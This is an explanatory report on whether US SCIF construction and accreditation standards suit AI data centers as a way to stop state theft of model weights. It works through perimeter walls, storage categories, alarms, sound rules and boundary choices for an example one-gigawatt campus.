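# Applying SCIF Standards to AI Data Centers

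## What a SCIF is and why it is proposed for AI data centers

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), is a room, area or building that the United States government has approved for work with its most closely held intelligence. Intelligence agencies, the military and private contractors use SCIFs to read reports, hold briefings and run classified computers. Since 2023, several authors have proposed that data centers for advanced artificial intelligence meet all or part of the same standard, to prevent foreign governments from stealing the AI systems inside. Whether that makes sense depends on what the SCIF rules require and how closely a data center resembles the rooms those rules were written for.

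Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified intelligence that could reveal how the government learned something. For example, a satellite photograph of an empty parking lot can be SCI if it shows how sharp the satellite's camera is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, formally defines SCI in *ICD 703* as classified national intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes, and that agencies must keep within formal access control systems, called compartments. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to these compartments, because an agency has to admit each person to each one separately.

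ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the directive known as ICD 705, allows agencies to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited SCIF. Accreditation is the government's formal decision that a space meets the standard.

The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), a guest article by a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, describes secure areas as ordinary offices, conference rooms and laboratories with unusual locks, heavy doors and no personal phones. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* reports that SCIFs range in size from a shipping container to an entire building, and counts data centers among them.

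### What the rules guard against

Under ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), or ICS 705-1, a SCIF should protect against compromising emanations (stray signals that reveal what equipment is processing), accidental observation or overhearing, disclosure by unauthorized persons, and forced entry. It should also detect anyone who gets in by stealth. Nearly all of these threats involve someone close by, whether at the window, behind the wall, in the parking lot with an antenna, or inside the room after hours.

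The detailed construction rules, set out in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), or Tech Spec, follow the same pattern. The Tech Spec has chapters on walls and windows, alarms, access control, sound, portable electronics, telephones and visitors. It also has separate provisions for aircraft, surface ships and submarines, but no chapter on computing halls. Computers were always in scope, since ICD 705 lists processing among the activities it governs, but the rules are written mainly for rooms where people talk, read paper and look at screens.

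### Four documents, from policy down to plywood

ICD 705 is the policy that requires every SCIF to meet uniform requirements. It also sets out who may accredit a SCIF and who may grant a waiver, and calls for more detailed standards. ICS 705-1 sets the physical and technical requirements in general terms. ICS 705-2 covers accreditation and the sharing of SCIFs between agencies; its 2016 edition is ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*. Finally, the Tech Spec gives builders specific instructions.

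The perimeter requirements become more detailed at each level. ICD 705 requires only uniform physical security. ICS 705-1 adds that walls, floor and ceiling must be solid, must be attached to each other and must show visible evidence if anyone breaks through. A 2012 correction to the Tech Spec specifies how to glue and screw the plywood and requires wall studs to be 16 inches apart.

| Document | What it settles | Editions |
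|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 | Policy: where SCI may be, who accredits, who waives | May 2010, with a later technical amendment |
| ICS 705-1 | Physical and technical standards | September 2010 |
| ICS 705-2 | Accreditation and reciprocal use | September 2010, December 2016, March 2022 |
| Tech Spec | Methods of construction and management | 1.2 (2012), 1.3 (2015), 1.4 (2017), 1.5 (2020), 1.5.1 (2021) |

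The 2022 date for ICS 705-2 comes from a contractor's blog post, Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*. The post reports that accreditations must now include an expiration date where one applies.

ICD 705 replaced an older directive, DCID 6/9, along with its manual, its annexes and three policy memoranda that had amended it between 2005 and 2007. According to Adamo Security's *How the ICD 705 policy is helping unify SCIF/SAPF construction standards*, individual agencies had added their own construction standards to DCID 6/9, while the Defense Department followed a separate document, JAFAN 6/9. A contractor with two government customers could therefore build an expensive room for one and find that the other would not accept it.

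This is why the rules emphasize reciprocity, in which one agency accepts a SCIF that another has accredited. ICS 705-1 requires agencies to accept a SCIF for the same type of use, as long as it has no waivers for standards it cannot meet. If an unusual building such as a data hall could be accredited only with waivers, every other agency would be free to refuse it.

Reciprocity still works unevenly. Industry representatives raised the issue at a government advisory committee in May 2025 because disputes between agencies prevented companies from sharing very costly facilities (Information Security Oversight Office, *Transcript of the 74th Meeting*, 2025). They raised it again ten months later.

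### Which edition is in force, and who looks after it

Version 1.5.1 of the Tech Spec, dated July 26, 2021, is still the current standard for building a SCIF. That revision only added a chapter on officers from allied governments who work in American SCIFs, so the construction text is the same as in version 1.5, from March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

Several published accounts suggest otherwise. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence issued a memorandum that, according to the Security Industry Association, required all SCIFs in the country to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Contractors began drawing up compliance plans for their older SCIFs. That October, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) went further in *Leasing SCIF Space*, telling clients of the law firm Holland & Knight that ODNI had rewritten ICD 705 earlier in the year and that SCIFs must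 now have radio-frequency shielding built into their walls, ceilings and doors.

The difference matters greatly to anyone estimating the cost of a data hall, and the stronger claim looks mistaken. The copy of ODNI's directive on the intelligence community's public website has an effective date of May 26, 2010. The 2010 text of ICS 705-1 calls for shielding only where a government specialist evaluates the need for it and finds it necessary. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that industry was still waiting for a new ICS 705-1 in March 2026, which a representative expected "in Q1". Perhaps the lawyers had seen a draft, or mistook the January memorandum for a new directive.

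*ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, reports that a government memorandum of May 4, 2026 withdrew the requirement to produce the compliance plans. According to the consultancy, version 1.5.1 remains the baseline, but a revision is coming and facilities that are already accredited will not be exempt from it. If a campus takes years to build, the version in force could easily change during construction.

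The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), part of ODNI, is responsible for the Tech Spec. Its predecessor, the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2012), prepared version 1.2. The NCSC website still offers training in SCIF management, but Defense One (2025) reported that a reorganization had cut the center's senior leadership. In the Information Security Oversight Office's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026), an industry speaker blamed the departure of government staff for delays to the new rules.

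### Model weights and the machines that hold them

The main espionage concern at an AI data center is theft of the model weights, rather than of documents. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them, using an enormous quantity of text and other data, until the model's outputs improve. The finished weights can be stored as a file. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single solid-state drive.

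Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware. A foreign government that copied it would get the product of a very expensive training run without paying for it. It could remove the developer's restrictions on the model's behavior, put the model to military or intelligence use, or study it for weaknesses to exploit in its users' systems. The original would stay in place, so the owner might not notice the theft for a long time, if ever.

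A training cluster is the set of machines that does this work. It consists of thousands of specialized chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one model together. The chips sit in long rows of tall metal racks, many to a rack, with thick bundles of cable overhead and pipes that bring coolant to the racks. The noise makes conversation difficult. There are few people, mostly technicians replacing failed parts, and hardly any desks, screens or paper. The weights are spread across the memory of many chips, with copies saved at intervals to storage, and a visitor could not learn anything about them by looking at the machines.

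How much protection such a place needs depends on who wants to get in. RAND, an American research organization, set out five security levels for this purpose in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Security Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professionals who go after easy targets. Level 3 is for criminal syndicates and hostile insiders, Level 4 for the routine operations of the most capable states. Security Level 5 (SL5) would plausibly withstand even the operations to which those states give top priority. (The SL5 Standard, a later document, turns the highest level into specific requirements.)

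SCIFs are proposed for AI data centers partly because their rules address state intelligence services, which are also the attackers at the upper levels. The government already has written specifications, officials who know how to apply them and builders who know how to follow them, so borrowing the SCIF rules would avoid the need to invent a new standard. The rules fit only partly, however, because a thief may never come near the building. Weights can leave over a network connection, through compromised software or with an employee who is authorized to be there, and a stronger wall does nothing about the first two.

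### Where a data center departs from the room behind the rules

An office suite for a few dozen analysts draws tens of kilowatts, while a one-gigawatt campus, for example, draws a million. Almost all of that power turns into heat, which water or air must carry away. Every power feed, pipe and duct that serves a data hall (the room with the computing racks) must pass through the boundary, and the Tech Spec sets criteria for anything that pierces a SCIF's perimeter. An office has only a few ducts and a cable entry that must meet these criteria.

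Closed storage requires all SCI to be kept in government-approved security containers, while open storage allows it to stay out. A running rack can't be locked in a safe, so a data hall that held SCI would in practice need open storage. Some requirements would be lighter, though. For example, ICS 705-1 requires sound protection only where people discuss SCI, and they are unlikely to do that beside loud cooling fans.

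Repair is a harder problem because hardware in a large training cluster fails daily. Technicians regularly bring in parts and remove others that may have held model weights an hour earlier. ICS 705-1 requires clearances or escorts for construction workers in an operating SCIF, but it treats their presence as an occasional disturbance.

Ownership may be the biggest difference. Under ICS 705-1, planning for a SCIF begins with sponsorship by an accrediting official, the government officer who can approve it. Contractors who run SCIFs have government customers who want classified work done, but a private AI company that trains commercial models has no such customer for the training, and so no obvious official to ask for sponsorship.

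### Classified contents, compliant construction and accreditation

Discussions of "SCIF-level" data centers tend to conflate three facts about a building, each of which can be true without the others: it holds classified data, it meets the construction rules, and it is accredited.

A lot of classified data is kept outside SCIFs. According to the Security Industry Association, the most common secure workspace is the Defense Department's open storage area, which holds classified material that belongs to no compartment. Since January 2026, contractors who follow the government's procedure have been able to approve their own open storage areas, according to the Information Security Oversight Office transcript. Under ICD 705, only the head of an intelligence agency or an official with delegated authority can approve a SCIF.

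A building can also follow the Tech Spec closely and still not be a SCIF. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that some manufacturers claim their structures are "built to SCIF standards" and ready for accreditation without changes, which may not be accurate. Conversely, a working SCIF may fall short of current construction standards, because ICD 705 let SCIFs already accredited in 2010 continue under the rules of their last approval.

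Commercial model weights do not concern or derive from intelligence sources and methods, so they are not SCI and ICD 705 does not apply to them. A model trained on intelligence reports would be different, because the definition of SCI includes information derived from such sources. An AI company may still build a data hall to the Tech Spec at its own expense, but the hall would have no legal standing as a SCIF. If the government later wanted to put SCI there, meeting the construction standard might not be enough. Under ICS 705-1, the accrediting official approves the design and the construction security plan before work starts, and a company that built first would have neither approval.

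## Deciding which part of a campus to protect

Planners of an AI data center have to decide what the facility protects and which attacks it must withstand before they can specify walls or alarms. SCIF planning starts the same way. In the Tech Spec, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center asks the accrediting official and the site security manager, who handles security for the project, to weigh the assets, threats and vulnerabilities of each proposed SCIF. They may conclude that a cheaper method is good enough, or that the site needs more than the standard. However, a builder needs a waiver to exceed a standard as well as to fall short of one, so a company with a government sponsor can't simply choose the strongest option for every measure.

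### What an attacker might want

Model weights are the most obvious target. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls them uniquely defensible because nobody can memorize terabytes of data or pass them on in conversation, and a transfer that large is hard to hide.

The encryption keys that protect stored weights are much easier to steal than the weights themselves. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a scrap of paper, and anyone who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key to decrypt them. IAPS also warns that attackers can infer keys by measuring the hardware's electromagnetic emissions or power use. The keys are therefore a stronger reason than the weights to shield a data hall against stray signals.

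Training code and research ideas are small too, and researchers talk about them. If the facility has to protect those conversations, its offices need soundproofing and restrictions on phones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, makes the required subset of ICD 705 depend on what a company wants to prevent. A company concerned only with theft of weights and keys would follow one subset, and a company that also fears sabotage and the theft of algorithms would follow another. Under the draft, the protected network can extend to remote offices, for example in San Francisco, which would then have to meet the same physical rules as the data center.

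SCIF rules are meant to prevent disclosure, so they are poorly suited to preventing sabotage. An attacker could stop a training run by disabling transformers or cooling pumps, which hold no secrets. Subtler damage could take a long time to find. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes accidental data corruption in a training run at Meta that took between several hours and several days to trace. In one case the fault affected 32 consecutive numbers out of two trillion. A saboteur would presumably try to make the corruption harder to find.

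Implants are components that an attacker has altered, or devices hidden inside equipment, and they usually arrive in ordinary deliveries. According to IAPS, attackers may tamper with cables, cooling systems and power systems, as well as computers, before they are installed. The main defenses are inspection and careful purchasing, and a larger boundary contains more equipment to inspect.

### The example campus

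The figures from here on describe an imaginary campus that draws one gigawatt at the meter. Each watt of computing requires another 0.25 watts for cooling, power conversion and the rest of the site, which leaves 800 megawatts for computing. The computers are accelerators, the specialized chips that train AI models (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs). Each rack holds 72 of them and draws 130 kilowatts.

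| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the meter | 1,000 MW | Assumed |
| Facility power per watt of computing | 1.25 W | Assumed |
| Power for computing | 800 MW | 1,000 ÷ 1.25 |
| Power and accelerators per rack | 130 kW, 72 accelerators | Assumed |
| Racks | about 6,150 | 800,000 kW ÷ 130 kW |
| Accelerators | about 443,000 | 72 per rack |
| Buildings and data halls | 8 buildings of 4 halls | Assumed |
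| Accelerators per building | about 55,000 | 443,000 ÷ 8 |
| Accelerators per hall | about 13,800 | 443,000 ÷ 32 |
| Accelerators replaced | about 40,000 a year, or 109 a day | Assumed 9 percent a year |

A gigawatt is realistic for the largest current sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* reproduces the research organization Epoch AI's estimates of whole-site power, updated in November 2026. It lists 1,037 megawatts for Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, 946 for Colossus 2 in Memphis and 824 for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Amazon plans 2,310 megawatts at New Carlisle by March 2028, so the one-gigawatt example may soon be small compared with the largest sites.

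The rack figures and the 1.25 ratio are less certain, but this uncertainty doesn't change the scale of the security problem. Nvidia's NVL72 racks hold 72 accelerators each, but other clusters use separate servers with eight accelerators each, and power per rack varies between generations. If each rack drew 200 kilowatts, the campus would have 4,000 racks and 288,000 accelerators. With the original rack figures and a ratio of 1.1, it would have about 7,000 racks and 500,000 accelerators.

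The calculation also gives all the computing power to accelerator racks, although a real cluster needs storage, network switches and ordinary servers. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes cluster management software, describes a 504-accelerator cluster with a two-petabyte storage system, separate networks for computing, storage and management, and three spares among its 63 servers. Supporting equipment would reduce the number of accelerators on the campus, but it also needs protection because storage holds saved copies of the weights and switches carry them.

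### How often accelerators need replacing

The replacement rate determines how often technicians must enter the protected area. Most published studies instead count interruptions, the events that stop a training job. A software bug or a memory error can cause an interruption, and restarting the job often fixes the problem without anyone touching the hardware.

Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model in 2024 is the best-known example. According to Lablup, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 accelerators. At that rate, a year would bring about 17 interruptions from all causes for every 100 accelerators.

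Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures from a job on about 32,000 accelerators, which had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight accelerators, that is about 10 interruptions a year per 100 accelerators. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused just under a third of them, and devices on the server's internal connections, some of which were also GPUs, caused another 18 percent. Accelerator faults would then interrupt training three to five times a year per 100 accelerators. But the same paper reports a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 accelerators, nearly three times as many per accelerator. With the same mix of causes, accelerator faults would interrupt training 9 to 15 times a year per 100 accelerators.

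It is unclear how many of these end in a replacement. Ten of the 17 failures that Lablup recorded over 55 days had a GPU error code, and for each of those codes Nvidia recommends restarting the job, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites two studies with very different results. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs, while a study of 256 GPUs found that restarts could resolve 73 percent. The remaining failures include those that needed a reset or repair as well as those that needed a replacement.

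*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that 128 second-hand accelerators, run for a year, had eight hardware failures that required a new part. That is 6.25 percent, though the eight include network cards and processors. The chips were old and served a finished model, which is less demanding than training. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a higher figure from IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of those failures required vendor repair. If IBM was counting servers with eight accelerators, and one accelerator failed each time, that would be 3 to 7.5 percent of accelerators a year.

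A rate from 3 to 9 percent would fit this evidence. The estimate for the example campus uses 9 percent because planning for too many technicians is safer than too few. That comes to about 40,000 accelerators a year, or 109 a day. At 3 percent, it would still be 36 a day. Failed network cards, cables and storage drives would add to the total.

Technicians do not need to make 109 separate visits, however. In Lablup's cluster, software isolates a server with a serious fault and moves its work to a spare, so the repair can wait. If a hall had enough spares, its operator could let a week's failures accumulate, about 24 accelerators, and have a crew handle them all in one visit.

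### Why running racks need open storage

The choice between open and closed storage affects how strong the walls must be. Closed storage requires locking up classified equipment as well as papers, according to the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), which sets design criteria for military SCIFs. An office can comply by putting laptops and removable drives in a safe every evening.

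A data hall can't do this. Technicians could in principle remove the storage drives, but the accelerators hold weights in memory while they run. The operator could shut down and clear the hall every night, but a training run lasts weeks and the hardware is too expensive to leave idle.

Two other categories in ODNI's standard ICS 705-1 are secure working areas and continuous operation, and only the second might avoid the problem. People can process SCI in a secure working area but not store it there. The Tech Spec requires them to move the SCI to approved storage or destroy it when everyone leaves, so racks couldn't keep running overnight in an empty hall. Continuous operation requires both staff and running machines 24 hours a day. A building with a permanently staffed control room inside the boundary might qualify if the accrediting official agreed. A single hall probably would not, unless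 the operator kept people among the racks at all hours, which would create an insider risk.

The remaining option, open storage, normally requires a SCIF in the United States to have perimeter walls reinforced with expanded metal or plywood. If the site has security in depth, meaning outer layers that make it more likely that someone detects an intruder before they reach the SCIF wall, the standard wall is enough, as it is for closed storage. Guards may also have longer to respond to an alarm.

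Under the Tech Spec, any one of several arrangements can count as security in depth:

- a fenced compound with a controlled gate for vehicles or pedestrians
- a building with its own access controls
- controlled offices with alarms next to or around the SCIF
- a military, government or contractor compound with a dedicated response force of US persons

Large AI campuses generally have a fence and a gate already, so most would nominally meet this condition. The accrediting official still has to accept it, and ICS 705-1 tells officials to consider it at government sites and at contractor sites with government sponsorship. A purely commercial campus has no such official, but its owner could use the same reasoning to decide how strong the walls should be.

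### Four possible boundaries

A company could protect the whole campus, one building, one data hall or a small group of racks. The last row of the table assumes 16 racks.

| Boundary | What falls inside | Who must enter | What crosses the line | What an outer fence adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | 443,000 accelerators, offices, power and cooling plant | Everyone who works on the site | Grid power, water, outside network links, all deliveries | Nothing, unless there is a second fence farther out |
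| One building | 55,000 accelerators, plus power and cooling rooms | Computer technicians, electricians, cooling engineers; about 14 replacements a day | Power, water, links to seven other buildings | Warning while an intruder crosses open ground |
| One data hall | 13,800 accelerators and their network equipment | Mostly computer technicians; three or four replacements a day | Every feed, pipe and cable for the racks, plus links to other halls | A layer outside the building's own doors |
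| Group of racks | About 1,150 accelerators | A small crew; about two replacements a week | The same services, plus all traffic with neighboring racks | A layer outside both the building and the hall |

A fence alone can't make the whole campus a SCIF, because a SCIF's perimeter needs a solid floor and ceiling. The company would have to enclose every building separately and treat the ground between them as a controlled area. That would protect transformers and chillers against sabotage, but the people who maintain them would need clearances or escorts for work that involves no secrets. The Department of Defense advises designers to keep utilities and general support spaces outside secure areas.

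At the other extreme, the protected area could be just a group of racks. The accelerators in Lablup's cluster have 192 gigabytes of memory each, so 72 of them could hold nearly 14 terabytes, or almost seven copies of a two-terabyte model. A small enclosure would therefore be enough for the master copies, the keys and some use of the finished model. It would be too small to train the model, and anything the rest of the hall needed from it would have to cross its boundary. An ordinary data center cage is made of wire mesh, which isn't solid construction, so it could only be a partition within a larger SCIF. A group of racks that stood alone would need a solidly built room around it.

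The way companies train large models is another reason against protecting only one building or hall. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 accelerators inevitably spans several buildings. Their system divides the accelerators into groups of several thousand, keeps each group within one building, and gives each group its own complete copy of the model. After a failure, a group can fetch the current state of the model directly from accelerators that are still running. If a run used the entire example campus this way, all eight buildings would hold copies of the weights, and a SCIF around one building would not protect the copies in the other seven.

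The boundary therefore has to cover every place where unencrypted weights are present, and the network links between those places also need protection. Drawing a separate boundary around each hall would produce 32 perimeters. The Tech Spec also forbids utilities that serve other areas from passing through a SCIF unless the accrediting official approves safeguards, so a coolant pipe that ran through one hall to reach the next would need that approval.

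For a company mainly worried about weights and keys, the most sensible perimeter probably encloses all four halls of a building and leaves the power and cooling plant outside. This gives eight perimeters and keeps most electricians and cooling engineers out. It also follows the Department of Defense's advice to merge neighboring SCIFs where possible, which saves on alarm systems and accreditation. If sabotage is a serious concern, the plant needs its own fences, guards and spare capacity, but it doesn't need to be a SCIF.

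### Compartmented areas inside a larger SCIF

Merging the halls would let more people near more of the weights. The SCIF rules address a similar problem by allowing compartmented areas, which are rooms or other areas within a SCIF for information that some of its occupants may not see. An AI company could use similar areas, for example, to separate two models or to keep the key servers away from the technicians who replace accelerators.

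The Tech Spec recognizes three types of compartmented area. Type I is for viewing and processing information at workstations, and does not permit storage or discussion. Type II also allows discussion and needs soundproofing. Type III is the only one that permits storage. Inside a SCIF already approved for open storage, a compartmented area with open storage needs little more than a private office with access control on the door. If the SCIF is approved only for closed storage, the inner area needs walls that meet the open-storage standard. Getting the halls as a whole approved for open storage would therefore make it cheaper to divide them later.

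Repairs would be awkward in a Type III area. Everyone with unrestricted access must be formally admitted to every compartment inside it, and visitors may enter only after staff have locked away whatever they aren't entitled to see. Read literally, these rules mean that technicians would have to be admitted to the compartments, or the operator would have to clear the racks before each visit. An accrediting official might accept another safeguard, but a group of 16 racks would need about two replacements a week, so the company would need the official's decision before settling the layout.

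## Walls, sound, alarms and doors

If each building had a boundary around its data halls, the example campus would need eight secure shells, each with six sides. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center holds floors and ceilings to the same standards as walls, and under its Tech Spec every door, window, duct, pipe and conduit is part of the perimeter.

### Walls, floor and ceiling

A SCIF's walls must run from the structural floor slab to the underside of the floor or roof above. Data halls often have a raised floor with cold air flowing beneath it, or a suspended ceiling that collects hot air. ODNI's standard ICS 705-1 forbids anchoring wall supports to either. If a wall stopped at the ceiling tiles, an intruder could lift a tile and climb over without damaging anything.

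The Tech Spec suggests three wall designs, all made of gypsum wallboard (ordinary drywall) on studs. It also gives criteria for vaults.

| Type | Construction | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Wall A | Three layers of drywall, one outside and two inside | US sites with closed storage, continuous operation or secure working areas, and open storage with security in depth |
| Wall B | Wall A plus steel mesh, fixed to the studs every six inches | US open storage without security in depth |
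| Wall C | Two layers of drywall outside, and one inside over half-inch plywood | Same as Wall B |
| Vault | Eight inches of reinforced concrete, or quarter-inch steel plate where concrete won't work | Open storage at the most threatened overseas sites |

Wall A, the likely choice for a fenced campus, is not very strong. The Tech Spec refers builders to Walls B and C when an overseas SCIF must resist forced entry for five minutes, so Wall A presumably resists it for less time.

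Existing brick, concrete or cinderblock walls can substitute for these designs if they are equally substantial, which would help a data center with a concrete shell. Data halls are taller than offices, so their walls may need thicker or heavier studs. Exceeding a standard normally requires a waiver, but the Department of Defense doesn't expect the stronger studs to need one because other building requirements call for them.

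The roof could be harder to deal with than the walls. A building 100 meters by 200 meters with eight-meter walls has 20,000 square meters of roof and 4,800 square meters of outer wall. A concrete floor slab is probably strong enough already, but a thin steel roof might not be.

### Doors and windows

A SCIF has only one primary door. It needs a government-approved deadbolt and combination lock, as well as an access control device for daytime use. Secondary entrances require the accrediting official's approval. Emergency exits have no hardware on the outside, and their alarms stay on 24 hours a day, even while people are working inside. Every perimeter door needs an automatic closer, an alarm and hinges that an intruder can't take apart from outside.

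These requirements suit an office better than a building that receives racks of computers. The Department of Defense advises against double doors on the perimeter. If a design has them, one leaf needs bolts at the top and bottom, a strip must cover the gap between the leaves, and each leaf needs its own alarm switch. Roll-up doors can't be soundproofed, so they are acceptable only where people don't discuss classified information. They must be made of 18-gauge steel or thicker, with deadbolts on both sides. Under the Tech Spec, someone with SCI access must watch any perimeter door while it is open, which could be most of the day when crews are moving racks into a new hall.

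Both documents recommend an entry vestibule where practical. This is a small room with a door at each end that keeps people outside from seeing in and lets less sound escape. The inner door is usually the secure one. In a data hall there is little to see or overhear, so a vestibule would be more useful as a place to check visitors and inspect what technicians are carrying.

Windows are a minor issue because data halls rarely have any. Any windows must not open, and those less than 18 feet above the ground, or above any platform that gives access to them, need alarms and protection against forced entry. The Department of Defense counts lower roofs, canopies and mechanical equipment as platforms, so a cooling unit beside the building could make these requirements apply to a high window.

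### Openings for air, pipes and cables

Vents and ducts larger than 96 square inches (roughly a 10-inch square or a round duct 11 inches across) need permanent bars or another barrier to stop a person from crawling through. The Tech Spec exempts openings with one dimension under six inches. Otherwise, builders can use half-inch steel bars welded six inches apart, several kinds of metal mesh, or fixed sound baffles no more than six inches apart. They must provide an access port for inspecting the barrier, normally inside the SCIF.

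Pipes and conduits need sealant around them on both sides of the wall. Power should enter at a single point, and builders must fill and cap any spare conduits. Metal pipes may need further treatment against stray signals.

The number and size of openings depend on how the operator cools the racks, and liquid cooling makes a SCIF perimeter much easier to build. Each hall on the example campus has 25 megawatts of computing. If outside air carried away all the heat, warming by 12°C and moving at five meters per second, the hall would need about 350 square meters of opening for incoming air and as much again for the exhaust. Water that warmed by 10°C and moved at two meters per second could carry the same heat through about 0.3 square meters of pipe in each direction. Bars would leave about 84 percent of an air opening clear, so the loss of airflow is manageable, but several hundred square meters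 of barred openings would still need inspection.

### How much wall each rack needs

The length of wall depends heavily on how the company divides the space. A single building of 100 by 200 meters has 600 meters of outer wall. Ten halls of 20 by 100 meters enclose the same area but have a combined perimeter of 2,400 meters. The table applies these dimensions to one of the example campus's buildings, which holds about 770 racks.

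| Enclosure | Total perimeter | Racks | Perimeter per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building, 100 × 200 m | 600 m | 770 | 0.8 m |
| Four halls, 50 × 100 m each | 1,200 m | 770 | 1.6 m |
| Ten halls, 20 × 100 m each | 2,400 m | 770 | 3.1 m |
| One group of racks, 20 × 20 m | 80 m | 16 | 5 m |

The totals for four and ten halls count shared walls twice. If the ten halls stood side by side, they would need about 1,500 meters of wall, because neighboring halls would share nine walls.

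The drywall would be a small part of the cost of such a building, but the work of sealing and inspecting it grows as fast as the amount of drywall. The Department of Defense tells inspectors to check the sealant along the top and bottom of both sides of a wall. One large enclosure would have 2.4 kilometers of sealant to check, and ten adjoining halls would have about six kilometers.

A larger enclosure has less wall per rack, but each rack still needs power and cooling from outside, so the total capacity of the pipes and cables running through the walls grows with the computing load. Dividing the building into halls adds more openings, because each hall needs its own primary door, emergency exits and network connections to the other halls.

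### What the sound rules protect

The Sound Transmission Class, or STC, is a number that describes how well a wall, door or other part of a building blocks airborne sound. A higher number means that less sound gets through. The Tech Spec uses two levels:

- **Sound Group 3**, at STC 45 or better, applies to ordinary SCIF perimeters. People outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it.
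- **Sound Group 4**, at STC 50 or better, applies to rooms with amplified sound, such as videoconference rooms. Even loud singing or a radio at full volume is faint or inaudible outside.

To test a room with instruments, a trained tester closes all the doors and places a loudspeaker six feet from the wall and four feet above the floor. The speaker plays sounds in the range of normal speech, at the volume specified for the room's sound group. The tester then checks many points along the walls, doors and vents. The tester can instead measure the Noise Isolation Class, which must be at least 40 for Group 3 and 45 for Group 4. The accrediting official can also approve a test without instruments.

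Assemblies tend to score higher in the laboratory than on site, where small gaps let sound through. The Department of Defense therefore tells designers to choose assemblies with a laboratory rating of at least STC 50 if the finished perimeter must reach STC 45, and at least STC 55 if it must reach STC 50.

Sound masking is a fallback for rooms that can't reach their sound group through normal construction. Loudspeakers or vibrating devices near the doors, windows and ducts produce noise louder than the conversations inside. An installer raises the volume until a listener outside can't understand the speech, and the volume then stays at that level. A fence or other barrier that keeps people out of earshot is also acceptable.

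The sound rules protect conversations, and the Tech Spec explicitly limits their purpose to preventing accidental overhearing, not deliberate interception with technical equipment. In a data hall, they would protect almost nothing except technicians' conversations about routine matters such as failed servers.

ODNI's ICS 705-1 limits acoustic protection to SCIFs where people discuss SCI, but the Tech Spec does not exempt data halls as clearly. It exempts doors in declared non-discussion areas, and it removes both acoustic and forced-entry requirements from closed storage areas where no discussion takes place. However, running racks need open storage, and the Tech Spec has no matching exemption for it. Its chapter on sound also calls for Sound Group 3 at the SCIF perimeter without mentioning an exception.

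Since the Tech Spec exists to carry out ICS 705-1, the exemption in ICS 705-1 should probably apply to the hall. A company with a government sponsor would still be wise to get a written decision from the accrediting official before it orders doors and ducts. A non-discussion hall could have roll-up doors and omit sound baffles, which the Department of Defense warns can significantly affect ventilation design. The control room and any meeting rooms would still need soundproofing if people discussed SCI there.

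Fan noise is not a reliable substitute for sound masking because it varies with computing load. It may also stop when the operator shuts down part of the hall for repairs, which is when technicians are most likely to be talking.

### Alarms and response times

A SCIF needs a working intrusion detection system whenever nobody is inside. Each perimeter door has a motion sensor nearby and a switch that must trigger before the door opens by more than its own thickness. Other motion sensors cover the routes to whatever the SCIF protects, but the Department of Defense doesn't require them to cover the whole room. To test them, someone takes four steps at one step per second, pauses for a few seconds and repeats this throughout the SCIF. The alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials.

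Data halls are difficult places for motion sensors. Tall racks block their view, so an operator would need sensors in many aisles, and hot exhaust air could set off those that detect infrared radiation. The Tech Spec allows only one false alarm every 30 days for each section of the system, after which someone must investigate the cause. Some commercial sensors reduce false alarms by reporting an intruder only when two technologies both detect one, but in a SCIF each technology must be able to raise the alarm independently.

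The alarm system's control unit sits inside the SCIF and reports over an encrypted line to a monitoring station, whose staff must be eligible for a Secret clearance. The system needs 24 hours of backup power. If it fails, people with SCI access must occupy the SCIF, or guards must watch the outside continuously, until the system is repaired.

How quickly guards must respond depends on the type of storage:

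| Storage | Maximum response time |
|---|---|
| Closed storage | 15 minutes |
| Open storage with security in depth | 15 minutes |
| Open storage without security in depth | 5 minutes |

The guards protect the SCIF until someone with SCI access arrives to search it. That person has 60 minutes to get there unless the accrediting official approves a different limit.

A five-minute response would be hard to achieve on a large campus. A guard driving two kilometers at 30 kilometers per hour would need four minutes just to reach the building, so the operator would probably need several guard posts. One post may be enough for a fifteen-minute response.

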